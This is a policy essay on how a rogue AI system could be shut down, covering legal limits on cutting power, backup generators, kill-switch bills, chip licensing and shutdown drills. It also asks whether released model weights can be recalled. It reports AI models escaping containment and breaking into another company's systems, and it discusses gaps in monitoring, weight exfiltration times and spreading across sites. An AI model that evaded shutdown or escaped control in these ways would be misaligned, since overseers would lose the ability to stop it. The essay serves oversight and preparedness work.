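Everyone agrees that a model stops when its chips lose power. People who think AI is easy to switch off disagree with people who think a loss of control would be permanent about whether anyone could cut the power in time. Someone has to notice the danger, decide to act, find the machines and turn them off. The attempt succeeds only if:

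Time to notice + time to decide + time to find + time to turn off < time the system needs to do its damage or move elsewhere

If the model is closed and its developer cooperates, everything after the first step can be done in a few hours. In June 2026, the White House gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to take down its newest AI, according to a news report quoted in OraCore's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis*, and Anthropic complied that evening. A system is much harder to stop if its developer can't reach the machines it runs on or refuses to shut it down.

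### What American law allows

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines whether US officials could cut off electricity to stop an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. It concludes that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law".

A utility can usually cut off a customer who doesn't pay, after giving notice. But American grid law doesn't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, as Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains. Nor does it cover the danger that computing in one building could pose to people thousands of miles away.

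If the companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option is to go to court. A judge could, for instance, order a data centre's operator to shut it down. American judges can issue emergency orders within a day, but someone first has to work out whom to sue and gather convincing evidence. Heatmap notes that the system might copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a catastrophe. They are more concerned about a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a data centre. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and begins to extract payments. The original developer has no control over the adapted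 model or its hardware. The attack seems serious enough to justify cutting the power, but perhaps not for officials to break the law to do so.

Cutting the power is the last of six responses that Colgan and colleagues list, because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Response | Who acts | Why it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Developer or deployer | Nobody notices the problem |
| Voluntarily cutting the system's network access and credentials | Developer or cloud company | The system has access that nobody knows about |
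| Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shutting down the site | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling or unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| Forcing network companies to disconnect the site | Internet and data-centre companies | A single missed connection keeps the site online |
| Disconnecting the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

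Colgan and colleagues warn that layers of defence don't fail independently, because a capable system would try to make them fail together. If six layers each had a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, all six would fail only once in a million cases. But if there were a 1% chance of something that defeated every layer at once, the overall risk would be about ten thousand times higher.

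### Backup power and small sites

Even a lawful order to the utility to cut power might not stop the computers, because data centres have backup generators. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which sites kept running after they lost their grid connection.

The US government relies on data centres' backup power in emergencies. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators and leave more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes an October order that lets a power distributor direct large customers to switch to backup supplies. Officials therefore have some power to take a data centre off the grid quickly, but it is meant to keep running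 on backup power.

Diesel generators eventually run out of fuel, and police could turn back the tankers that resupply them. It is harder to cut the power to sites that generate their own all the time. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that dozens of gas turbines supply Colossus, so someone would have to shut off the turbines or their gas as well as the grid connection.

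Finding the right building may be harder still. Colgan and colleagues expect the sites that could run a model to be "more numerous, smaller and less visible" than the sites that could train one, because they need far fewer chips. If training took 100,000 chips and running one copy took 100, at 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the training site would use 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. The copy would use 150 kilowatts, less than many large supermarkets, and a utility would hardly notice it.

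The Brown paper's pessimistic conclusion covers only US authority and the easier problem of stopping systems that can't quickly re-establish themselves on other computers. Colgan and colleagues say some agents already seem able to move to almost any device, and that pulling the plug is unlikely to work on a system that can move faster than people can find it.

An AI system is harder to stop when it runs at many sites. If operators have a 99% chance of shutting down any one site in time, their chance of shutting down all of 100 sites is only about 37%. Vermeer concluded in November 2025 that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable against an AI system that had spread worldwide. Shutting down large parts of the internet would badly disrupt society and probably still miss some copies. "Hunter/killer" AI, which would track down the rogue system, is speculative and might itself get out of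 control. He told Hall that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

### What companies have changed

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems during tests in July 2026 stole no customer data, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks and tightened its procedures. The Safety Report's judgements about what AI systems can do date from February, before this incident and the Brown paper.

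Under OpenAI's new procedure, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Axios. They don't have to prove the danger first. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the July break-in. That is encouraging, but it's easier to design a monitor that catches an incident already studied than one that catches the next. False alarms could also soon make managers want a looser rule. If the monitor raised 20 a day and staff couldn't clear two of them in time, OpenAI would have to pause work twice a day.

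A fast shutdown procedure helps only if someone has noticed the problem, and Anthropic's figures suggest that noticing is the weak point. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. Anthropic designed these attacks specially, so the results don't show how often the monitoring would miss real misbehaviour.

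Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator stop a single request, session or agent, or a company's entire account. It may be useful mainly because a manager who would hesitate to stop every agent might readily stop one.

### The House bill

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on July 23. It would apply to companies that offer AI systems to others, earn at least $500 million a year from them, and used computing power worth over $100 million to develop them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down.

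The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after an incident. Incidents include interference with a shutdown, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and a system's pursuit of a goal its developer didn't intend. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request wouldn't suspend the order.

A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a developer with revenue of $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, the maximum fine would be a fifth of its revenue. That would hurt the company, but it might still disobey if it thought the order was wrong.

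The bill would help most when the developer still controls the model, as Anthropic did in June. It would help much less in the Brown example. The mid-sized firm probably earns too little from AI for the bill to cover it, and the original developer cannot switch off the adapted model. The bill also gives the government no new power over utilities. Colgan and colleagues similarly complain that current proposals in general concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

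TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in as support for the bill. It's unclear whether the bill would have applied, because it excludes incidents during structured testing. A government lawyer could argue that a test is no longer structured once the model has broken into another company's computers.

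TechRepublic also points out that a government shutdown would cause difficulty for businesses that rely on the model. The bill partly addresses this by requiring officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require a move to a backup or an earlier version. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes the stronger objection that the switch could itself cause a disaster if an attacker learned to trigger it while hospitals depended on the model. This is a good reason to protect the switch carefully, but much of the danger exists without the bill because companies can already turn off their own services.

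The bill was still in committee in mid-September, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### Chips that need permission to run

Another proposal would stop AI chips without anyone having to find the machines or cut their power. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested chips that work only with a valid licence. Nitzberg, the Berkeley researcher, told Hall about a similar idea, in which every data-centre chip would need a message from the authorities each minute and would stop if none arrived, even if backup generators were still supplying power.

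The think tank itself says that today's versions of the technology would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries would have to agree to put it in all cutting-edge chips. Older chips would also remain in use without the lock. If chips last five years and manufacturers sell the same number each year, half of those in use would still lack it two and a half years after it became compulsory. Running a model takes so few chips that even the last few per cent without the lock could be enough.

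The message service would also become a single point of failure, because a fault in it could stop every chip that depended on it, including those that hospitals use. The *Washington Examiner*'s objection applies more strongly to this design than to the House bill.

### Why Britain refused a kill switch

An amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, could have given ministers "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during an AI emergency. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

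The UK government rejected a call for an AI kill switch, and the Cabinet Office said on September 11 that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). The government argued that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if they remained available elsewhere, according to the BBC report cited in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thinks that one country's switch would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI providers, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*.

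The government is right about a model that runs in Virginia and serves customers in Leeds. Its argument is weaker for a system that runs in a British data centre and attacks British hospitals, a case much like the Brown example. A power to shut down that data centre could be valuable even though it would not affect copies abroad.

In October, the British government proposed a different power. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise companies that refuse. Smith objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and that regulation already delays some of them. Inspections might prevent some emergencies, but the power to inspect wouldn't let the government stop a system during one.

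### Rehearsed shutdowns

Much of this disagreement is about how long a shutdown would take, which a drill could measure. A government could have a harmless program imitate a real agent in a data centre, then ask the developer, the cloud company and the utility to stop it. The drill should start without warning, preferably on a weekend night, and responders shouldn't know in advance which site the program is running at. Some rounds should include backup generators, and others should exclude the developer's staff. American nuclear power stations already have to hold a full emergency exercise every two years, but the House bill doesn't require any drills or set a deadline in hours.

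Observers should time each step separately, because new laws may not speed up the slowest step. In the Brown example, the system operates for weeks before anyone notices. A law that cut the time to decide from two days to an hour would barely change the total time needed to stop the system. The law could still be decisive if the system tried to spread only after people began to act against it.

The results would be of little use without an estimate of how quickly a system could move to other computers. If a model's weights filled two terabytes, sending them over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would be fast enough, but a court order that took a day would come too late. A connection ten times as fast would cut the transfer to under half an hour, and even OpenAI's rule might then be too slow.

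A harmless program used in a drill doesn't resist being shut down, so a real shutdown could take longer. If sites of every kind stopped within an hour in repeated drills, that would be good evidence that people could stop a system on known machines, but not one that had already spread to others. If some sites were still running a day later, the physical ability to cut their power would be little reason to expect that people could stop a system quickly in an emergency.

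Data centre operators can also gain time by slowing the transfer. If an operator limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of a gigabit per second, the same file would take more than 18 days to leave, which should be long enough even for a court to act.

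## Whether released model weights can be recalled or made harmless

Slowing a data centre's outgoing traffic can't protect weights that the developer has already put on a public website. People often compare such a release to emitting carbon dioxide, because neither can simply be taken back. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can always release a closed model later but can't close an open one.

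Bengio and colleagues found that a "wholesale rollback" of downloaded copies is impossible. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a new file that corrects a fault, but users decide whether to install it, and anyone who liked the fault will keep the old file. By contrast, when the developer of a closed model corrects a fault, every user gets the corrected version with their next request.

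### What happens after a release

The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, then one of the strongest open-weight models, on July 27, 2026. That evening, Willison (2026) noted that seven companies were already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. By August 4, a user had put another copy on Hugging Face under the title *Kimi K3*. The copy is about 1.6 terabytes, small enough to fit on a portable hard drive. Forkast points out that the drive's owner can run the model on machines with no internet connection.

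Users also make their own versions of a released model. Some shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, some train the model further for a particular language or profession, and some remove its safeguards. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, and many of them were modified versions of others.

Download counts are a poor guide to how many people have a copy. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads, but automated systems often fetch the same files repeatedly, and many people delete what they download.

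Use is easier to measure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. Most people who use a very large open-weight model probably pay a company to run it and never hold the weights themselves.

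A developer can also lose control of a closed model if someone steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### A recall with a thousand holders

Suppose a developer discovers that a released model is dangerous and asks everyone to delete it. If 1,000 people hold a copy and each independently keeps it with a probability of 1%, the chance that no copy survives is:

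0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%

On average, ten copies would survive. The table gives the chance of a complete recall for other numbers of holders.

| Holders | Each keeps a copy with probability 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 0.005% |

A developer who had given the weights to only 20 trusted partners could probably recall every copy. With 100,000 holders, a recall would almost certainly fail even if only one holder in 10,000 ignored it.

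Real holders don't decide independently. A law with heavy penalties might persuade thousands of them to delete their copies at once, so the true chance of a complete recall could be higher than the chance in the table. But a complete recall is impossible if even one holder is determined to keep the file.

If people removed 90% of the excess carbon dioxide from the air and kept it out, they would eventually eliminate nearly 90% of the warming it causes. But if they deleted 90% of the copies of a released model, anyone who wanted it could still get it from the other 10%. Even one surviving copy could replace all the deleted ones. If every holder passed the file to one new person each day, one copy would become more than 1,000 in ten days.

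In this respect, released weights resemble an invasive species more than a gas. Britain eradicated the coypu, a large South American rodent that had escaped from fur farms, but trappers needed most of the 1980s to catch the last ones. Copies of model weights would be harder to find, because files don't leave tracks as coypus do.

How much a partial recall helps depends on the kind of harm. Some harms, such as fake sexual images of real people, grow with the number of users. If hosts withdrew an image model and nine in ten of its users stopped using it, the number of new victims might fall by roughly nine-tenths, so the comparison with carbon dioxide would hold fairly well. Other harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon, need only one determined group. A partial recall would do little to prevent these, because such a group would be the least likely to delete its copy.

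### Why released weights may matter less with time

The largest models need a lot of hardware to run. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill about 15 chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

This barrier is weakened because people can rent chips and small models keep improving. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the best models within a year. Someone with a gaming computer can't run Kimi K3, but may be able to run an equally capable model a year later.

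Hosts can also withdraw a model. Bengio and colleagues think that removal from sites such as Hugging Face is a significant obstacle for many casual wrongdoers, though motivated ones can find a copy elsewhere. If most use goes through commercial hosts, governments could end most of it by ordering a fairly small number of companies to stop hosting the model, provided that the countries where those companies operate agreed. Hard drives also fail, so a model that nobody copies will eventually disappear. This will probably happen to most of the 200,000 models on Hugging Face, but it is less likely to happen to a model that people want because it is dangerous.

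The best argument that a release does no permanent harm is that a fixed model loses relative power as other models and defences improve. On Moonshot's in-house test of how well models exploit real software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 81% three months later (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). An attacker with only the older model would be at a serious disadvantage against defenders using the newer one.

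Defenders benefit only if their repairs reach users in time. In an experiment that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Biological defences take even longer to reach people, because a vaccine takes months or years to develop and distribute, while a browser can be updated overnight. A released model's hacking ability may therefore lose most of its value within a few years, while any help it gives with biological weapons could stay dangerous for much longer.

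Someone may always have a copy of a widely copied model. But if recovery means that the file no longer gives attackers an advantage, it might take only a few years and wouldn't require anyone to delete the file.

### How others can make a released model stronger

A released model can become more capable when other people train it further or connect it to new tools, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide doesn't become more potent after someone emits it. The improvement can be large. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving much more training to Kimi K3, whose weights anyone could already download, and the score on the hacking test rose from 33.3% to 81%. Few others have Moonshot's staff, data and chips, but a large company or a government could have attempted the same thing.

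People who have the weights can also remove a model's safeguards, and one person who does so can share the modified model with everyone else. Tse and colleagues note that even well-meant training, for instance on a company's own documents, can weaken safeguards.

This makes testing before a release harder. A developer who tests only the finished model learns what it can do now, but others may later make it capable of much more. Tse and colleagues recommend that testers try to make the model as dangerous as a skilled person intent on misuse could, and base the release decision on that version. Even then, testers can't anticipate every training method and tool that people will invent later.

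### How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones

Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which limits how much a new open-weight release adds to what people can already do. Withdrawing a closed model can keep an ability unavailable only until open-weight models catch up.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models by finding the first public closed model with the same score on a general index. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model appeared over the next month, so the lag had grown to 93 days by December 3.

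Others have measured hacking ability separately. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on short tasks and on simulated attacks against company networks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index that Epoch AI compiles.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
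|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

For most of 2025, AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking, so the gap seems to have narrowed. Barry's later figure is near the top of AISI's 2026 range, but it isn't good evidence that the gap has widened again, because the two used different tests. These figures all compare models that the public can use. Companies may have had equally capable models in private for some time before releasing them.

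Claude Fable 5 reached the same general score as Amazon Ergo in June, just before Fable 5's withdrawal. Less than six months later, anyone could download Ergo. Ergo may well be worse than Fable 5 at hacking, since the index covers many abilities. Still, withdrawing a closed model may delay the spread of its abilities by only a few months.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. During those months, they can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before open-weight models of similar ability arrive.

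### Removing dangerous material before training

People can remove safeguards that a developer adds to a finished model, so some developers try to stop the model from learning dangerous things during training. They filter the training data, for example by deleting texts about making weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering can be ten times more effective at preventing harmful retraining than defences added afterwards. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), describes filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove.

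In October 2026, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to keep the model from extending what freely available models could do. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on a hacking test, and the released version solved 81%.

The reduction was modest. Filtering removed only about a sixth of the roughly 57 points that the unfiltered version had gained over Kimi K3, though it doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. One company's restraint also does little unless its competitors show the same restraint. Moonshot reported a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, so an attacker who found Kimi's abilities insufficient could download that instead.

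Hacking may be especially hard to filter out, because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix. Removing everything relevant would probably make the model worse at programming. Knowledge of dangerous germs is narrower, so filtering seems more promising there. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which filtered models resisted harmful retraining and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks.

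They also describe two limits. A user can supply the missing information with a request, or let the model look it up. And researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities, so a developer can't be sure it has removed the right texts.

### Weights that resist retraining

Other researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive further training. They don't have to be unbreakable. If removing a safeguard cost as much as training a comparable model from scratch, the release would give an attacker almost no advantage in the area the safeguard covers.

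Existing methods are far from making released weights harmless. Some techniques meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge only hide it, according to Tse and colleagues, and a small amount of further training has brought it back. A newer method confines selected abilities to separate parts of the model during training and leaves those parts out of the release, but researchers have shown this to work only at small scale.

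Another proposal is to encrypt the weights so that chips can run them only with authorisation. If this worked for a leading model, the developer could switch off copies on other people's computers. The model would then be about as easy to withdraw as a closed one, and users would lose one of the main reasons for wanting open weights.

### The case for release

Many users benefit from having weights that nobody can recall. AISI writes that open-weight models offer "a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate". If Legion LegalTech had been running an open-weight model on its own computers in June, no order to a supplier could have taken the model away.

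Open weights also help people whom large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases on phones with no signal. With open weights, hospitals and law firms can also keep confidential records on their own machines.

Outsiders can study an open-weight model much more closely than a closed one because they can examine the numbers inside it as well as its answers. This access lets them check the developer's claims, and some safety research at AISI depends on it. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help small companies test their defences, but they also help criminals.

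Supporters of release also argue that it prevents a few companies or governments from controlling AI. This argument deserves serious attention because a permanent dictatorship supported by obedient machines would be harder to establish if many people had capable models of their own. Release might therefore make one irreversible disaster less likely while making others more likely.

People disagree most about whether open weights favour attackers or defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI companies' safety practices, thinks this is overstated.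 He says hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

Papadatos seems right about hospitals, which often run old software that they can't easily replace. But his argument is against releasing models with dangerous abilities, not against open weights in general. Most of the benefits of open weights don't depend on those abilities. A cassava farmer, for example, doesn't need a model that can hack a bank. The disagreement is therefore mainly about a small number of very capable models.

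Even for those models, each release may look harmless if a slightly weaker model is already available. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up. If each of ten releases raised the risk of a serious attack by 5%, together they would raise it by about 63%.

### From the 2024 American position to the frameworks of 2026

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, published a report on open-weight models. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

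This approach was reasonable at the time. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task, so the government could expect more warning than it would get now. The weakness is that monitoring can't reverse a model's release, though it can improve decisions about later models.

The White House presented a voluntary testing framework to AI companies in August 2026. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework exempts open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would go to the government before release, although open-weight models could face review later if their abilities increased sharply.

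If reversibility were the only consideration, it would make more sense to exempt closed models than open-weight ones, because a mistake with a closed model is much easier to correct. The best defence of exempting open-weight models is that closed models reach new abilities first, so testing them gives the government a few months' notice of what open-weight models will be able to do. That notice is useful only if someone can still delay a dangerous open release, and the framework is voluntary even for the models it covers.

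Mozilla reports that American officials, considering what to do about Chinese models, debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower approach that includes limits on government purchases and support for American competitors. A ban could have stopped law-abiding companies from using the models, but it wouldn't have removed existing copies.

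The framework by Tse and colleagues, which the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Under it, developers can release green models fully, but should restrict yellow ones or release them in stages, and should hold back red ones. If a model turns out to be red after its release, the framework relies on defences elsewhere in society.

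Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security organisations tested it first, a wider group then got access through Z.ai's service, and the company published the weights last. Until then, Z.ai could still have withdrawn the model. A staged release is therefore a good way to catch problems that appear within weeks, but it can't help with those that appear only after the weights are public.

### How to tell whether a release does lasting harm

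The evidence of harm so far is mixed. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. A year later, the Singapore Consensus linked them to many cases of misuse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it more likely than closed release does.

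An attacker who used an open-weight model might have managed equally well with something else, so a count of incidents doesn't show how much risk the release added. Researchers could estimate the added risk by giving comparable teams the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Some teams would use the open-weight model without its safeguards, some a closed model with its safeguards, and some only ordinary software and the internet. If the first group did no better than the others, the release would have added little risk.

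To find out whether the harm lasts, researchers would have to repeat such tests for years. They could keep the original weights of a model such as Kimi K3 and test them every six months against copies of networks with up-to-date defences. If the model broke into 60% of the networks at first and 5% two years later, the recovery time for the hacking threat would be about two years, even though the weights would still be widely available.

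They should also test the strongest modified version available at each date. If the original became harmless but modified versions stayed dangerous, they would have to find out whether that danger still depended on the release. One way is to compare the modified versions with the best models that other developers had built independently. If the independent models were just as capable, the old release would no longer make much difference.

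When a large hosting site next withdraws a popular model, researchers could also record how quickly copies reappear, how many users switch to another model, and whether the kinds of misuse that need many users become less common. If misuse fell substantially and stayed low, hosts would have more power to limit the damage than the recall calculation suggests. Researchers would still learn little about a single determined group, which could have kept its copy and used it unnoticed.

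## How quickly each becomes irreversible

Whether people can prevent an irreversible change depends partly on how much warning they get. If they see the danger only after they can no longer prevent the damage, being willing to act won't help.

It helps to separate four intervals. The time to commitment runs from a cause, such as an emission or the release of a model, to the point after which people can't realistically prevent the change. The time to visible harm runs from that point until someone notices damage. People then need time to decide, and their decision needs time to take effect. If they wait for visible harm before they act, they keep adding to the problem:

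Extra commitment = yearly addition × (years to visible harm + years to decide + years to take effect)

Suppose a factory leaks a chemical into the ground and the chemical reaches a town's wells ten years later. The town argues about it for five years, and the repair takes two. By then, 17 years of leaks have reached the wells or are on their way.

### Climate change

A tonne of carbon dioxide commits the world to long-lasting warming as soon as it enters the air, unless someone later removes it. In practice the commitment often comes earlier, when a coal station is built, because its owner will probably run it for decades.

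Most of the warming from a carbon dioxide release occurs within about ten years. *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after a carbon dioxide emission* (Ricke and Caldeira, 2014) combined the results of carbon-cycle and climate models. The median time from a release to its greatest warming was 10.1 years, and 90% of the results fell between 6.6 and 30.7 years. This contradicted a common belief that only later generations would benefit from emission cuts. Zickfeld and Herrington (2015) corrected the result in one respect, finding that the lag grows with the size of the release. After a very large release, the peak may take centuries, though most of the warming still comes early. Sea level responds much more slowly than temperature.

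The warming takes longer to notice. A year of emissions adds only about 0.02 °C, while natural fluctuations shift the global temperature by roughly 0.1 °C from one year to the next. The IPCC first concluded in 1995 that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. By then people had emitted some 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, enough to cause nearly 0.7 °C of warming.

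Deciding to act also took decades. The essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* lists the first World Climate Conference in 1979, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. Between the IPCC's 1995 conclusion and the Paris Agreement, people emitted roughly another 700 billion tonnes of CO2, enough to cause about 0.3 °C of warming.

The decision then takes effect only as fast as people replace their equipment. If power stations last 40 years and owners replace them at a steady rate, half of the old ones are still running after 20 years. Britain took nine years to close its last coal stations after announcing that it would, even though its conditions were unusually good.

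Even fast emissions cuts take years to affect the temperature noticeably. Suppose the world cut its emissions by 5% every year, starting from 40 billion tonnes. Compared with constant emissions, this would avoid about 95 billion tonnes in the first ten years, or 0.04 °C of warming, which is too little to notice. After 20 years, it would have avoided about 310 billion tonnes and 0.14 °C, but few of the politicians who introduced the cuts would still be in office.

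### AI

Changes involving AI don't all become irreversible at the same speed, because they spread in different ways. The table compares carbon dioxide with published model weights and with dependence on AI.

| | Carbon dioxide | Published model weights | Dependence on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to commitment | None, unless people remove the gas | Days | Years |
| Time to visible harm | About 10 years for most of the warming, decades to notice it | Anything from days to years | Perhaps not until a long outage |
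| Time to decide | Decades | Days for a website to remove a file, years for a law | Unknown |
| Time to take effect | Decades | No complete recall, months or years for defences | Years to retrain people |

A loss of control doesn't appear in the table because nobody has observed one, so any figures would be guesses.

The problem also changes while people are deciding what to do about it. New generations of models arrive within months. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). At that pace, a rule that takes two years to write would apply to models nine or ten generations newer than the one that prompted it.

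A single company can carry out some decisions very quickly, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 within hours. Laws take much longer. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, it included no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added such rules later, and they took effect in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal.

### What METR's time horizons measure

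The best-known measure of AI's pace comes from METR, which tests what AI models can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

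To measure a horizon, METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which has roughly this form:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With b = 1, the model has about a 0.1% chance of completing a task a thousand times as long as its horizon.

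METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often take it for the length of time an AI system can work unsupervised. METR adds that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark. METR compares the people it times to a new employee or a freelancer, who would take longer than someone who already knew the project. In its studies, AI did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when the scoring covered the overall quality of the work.

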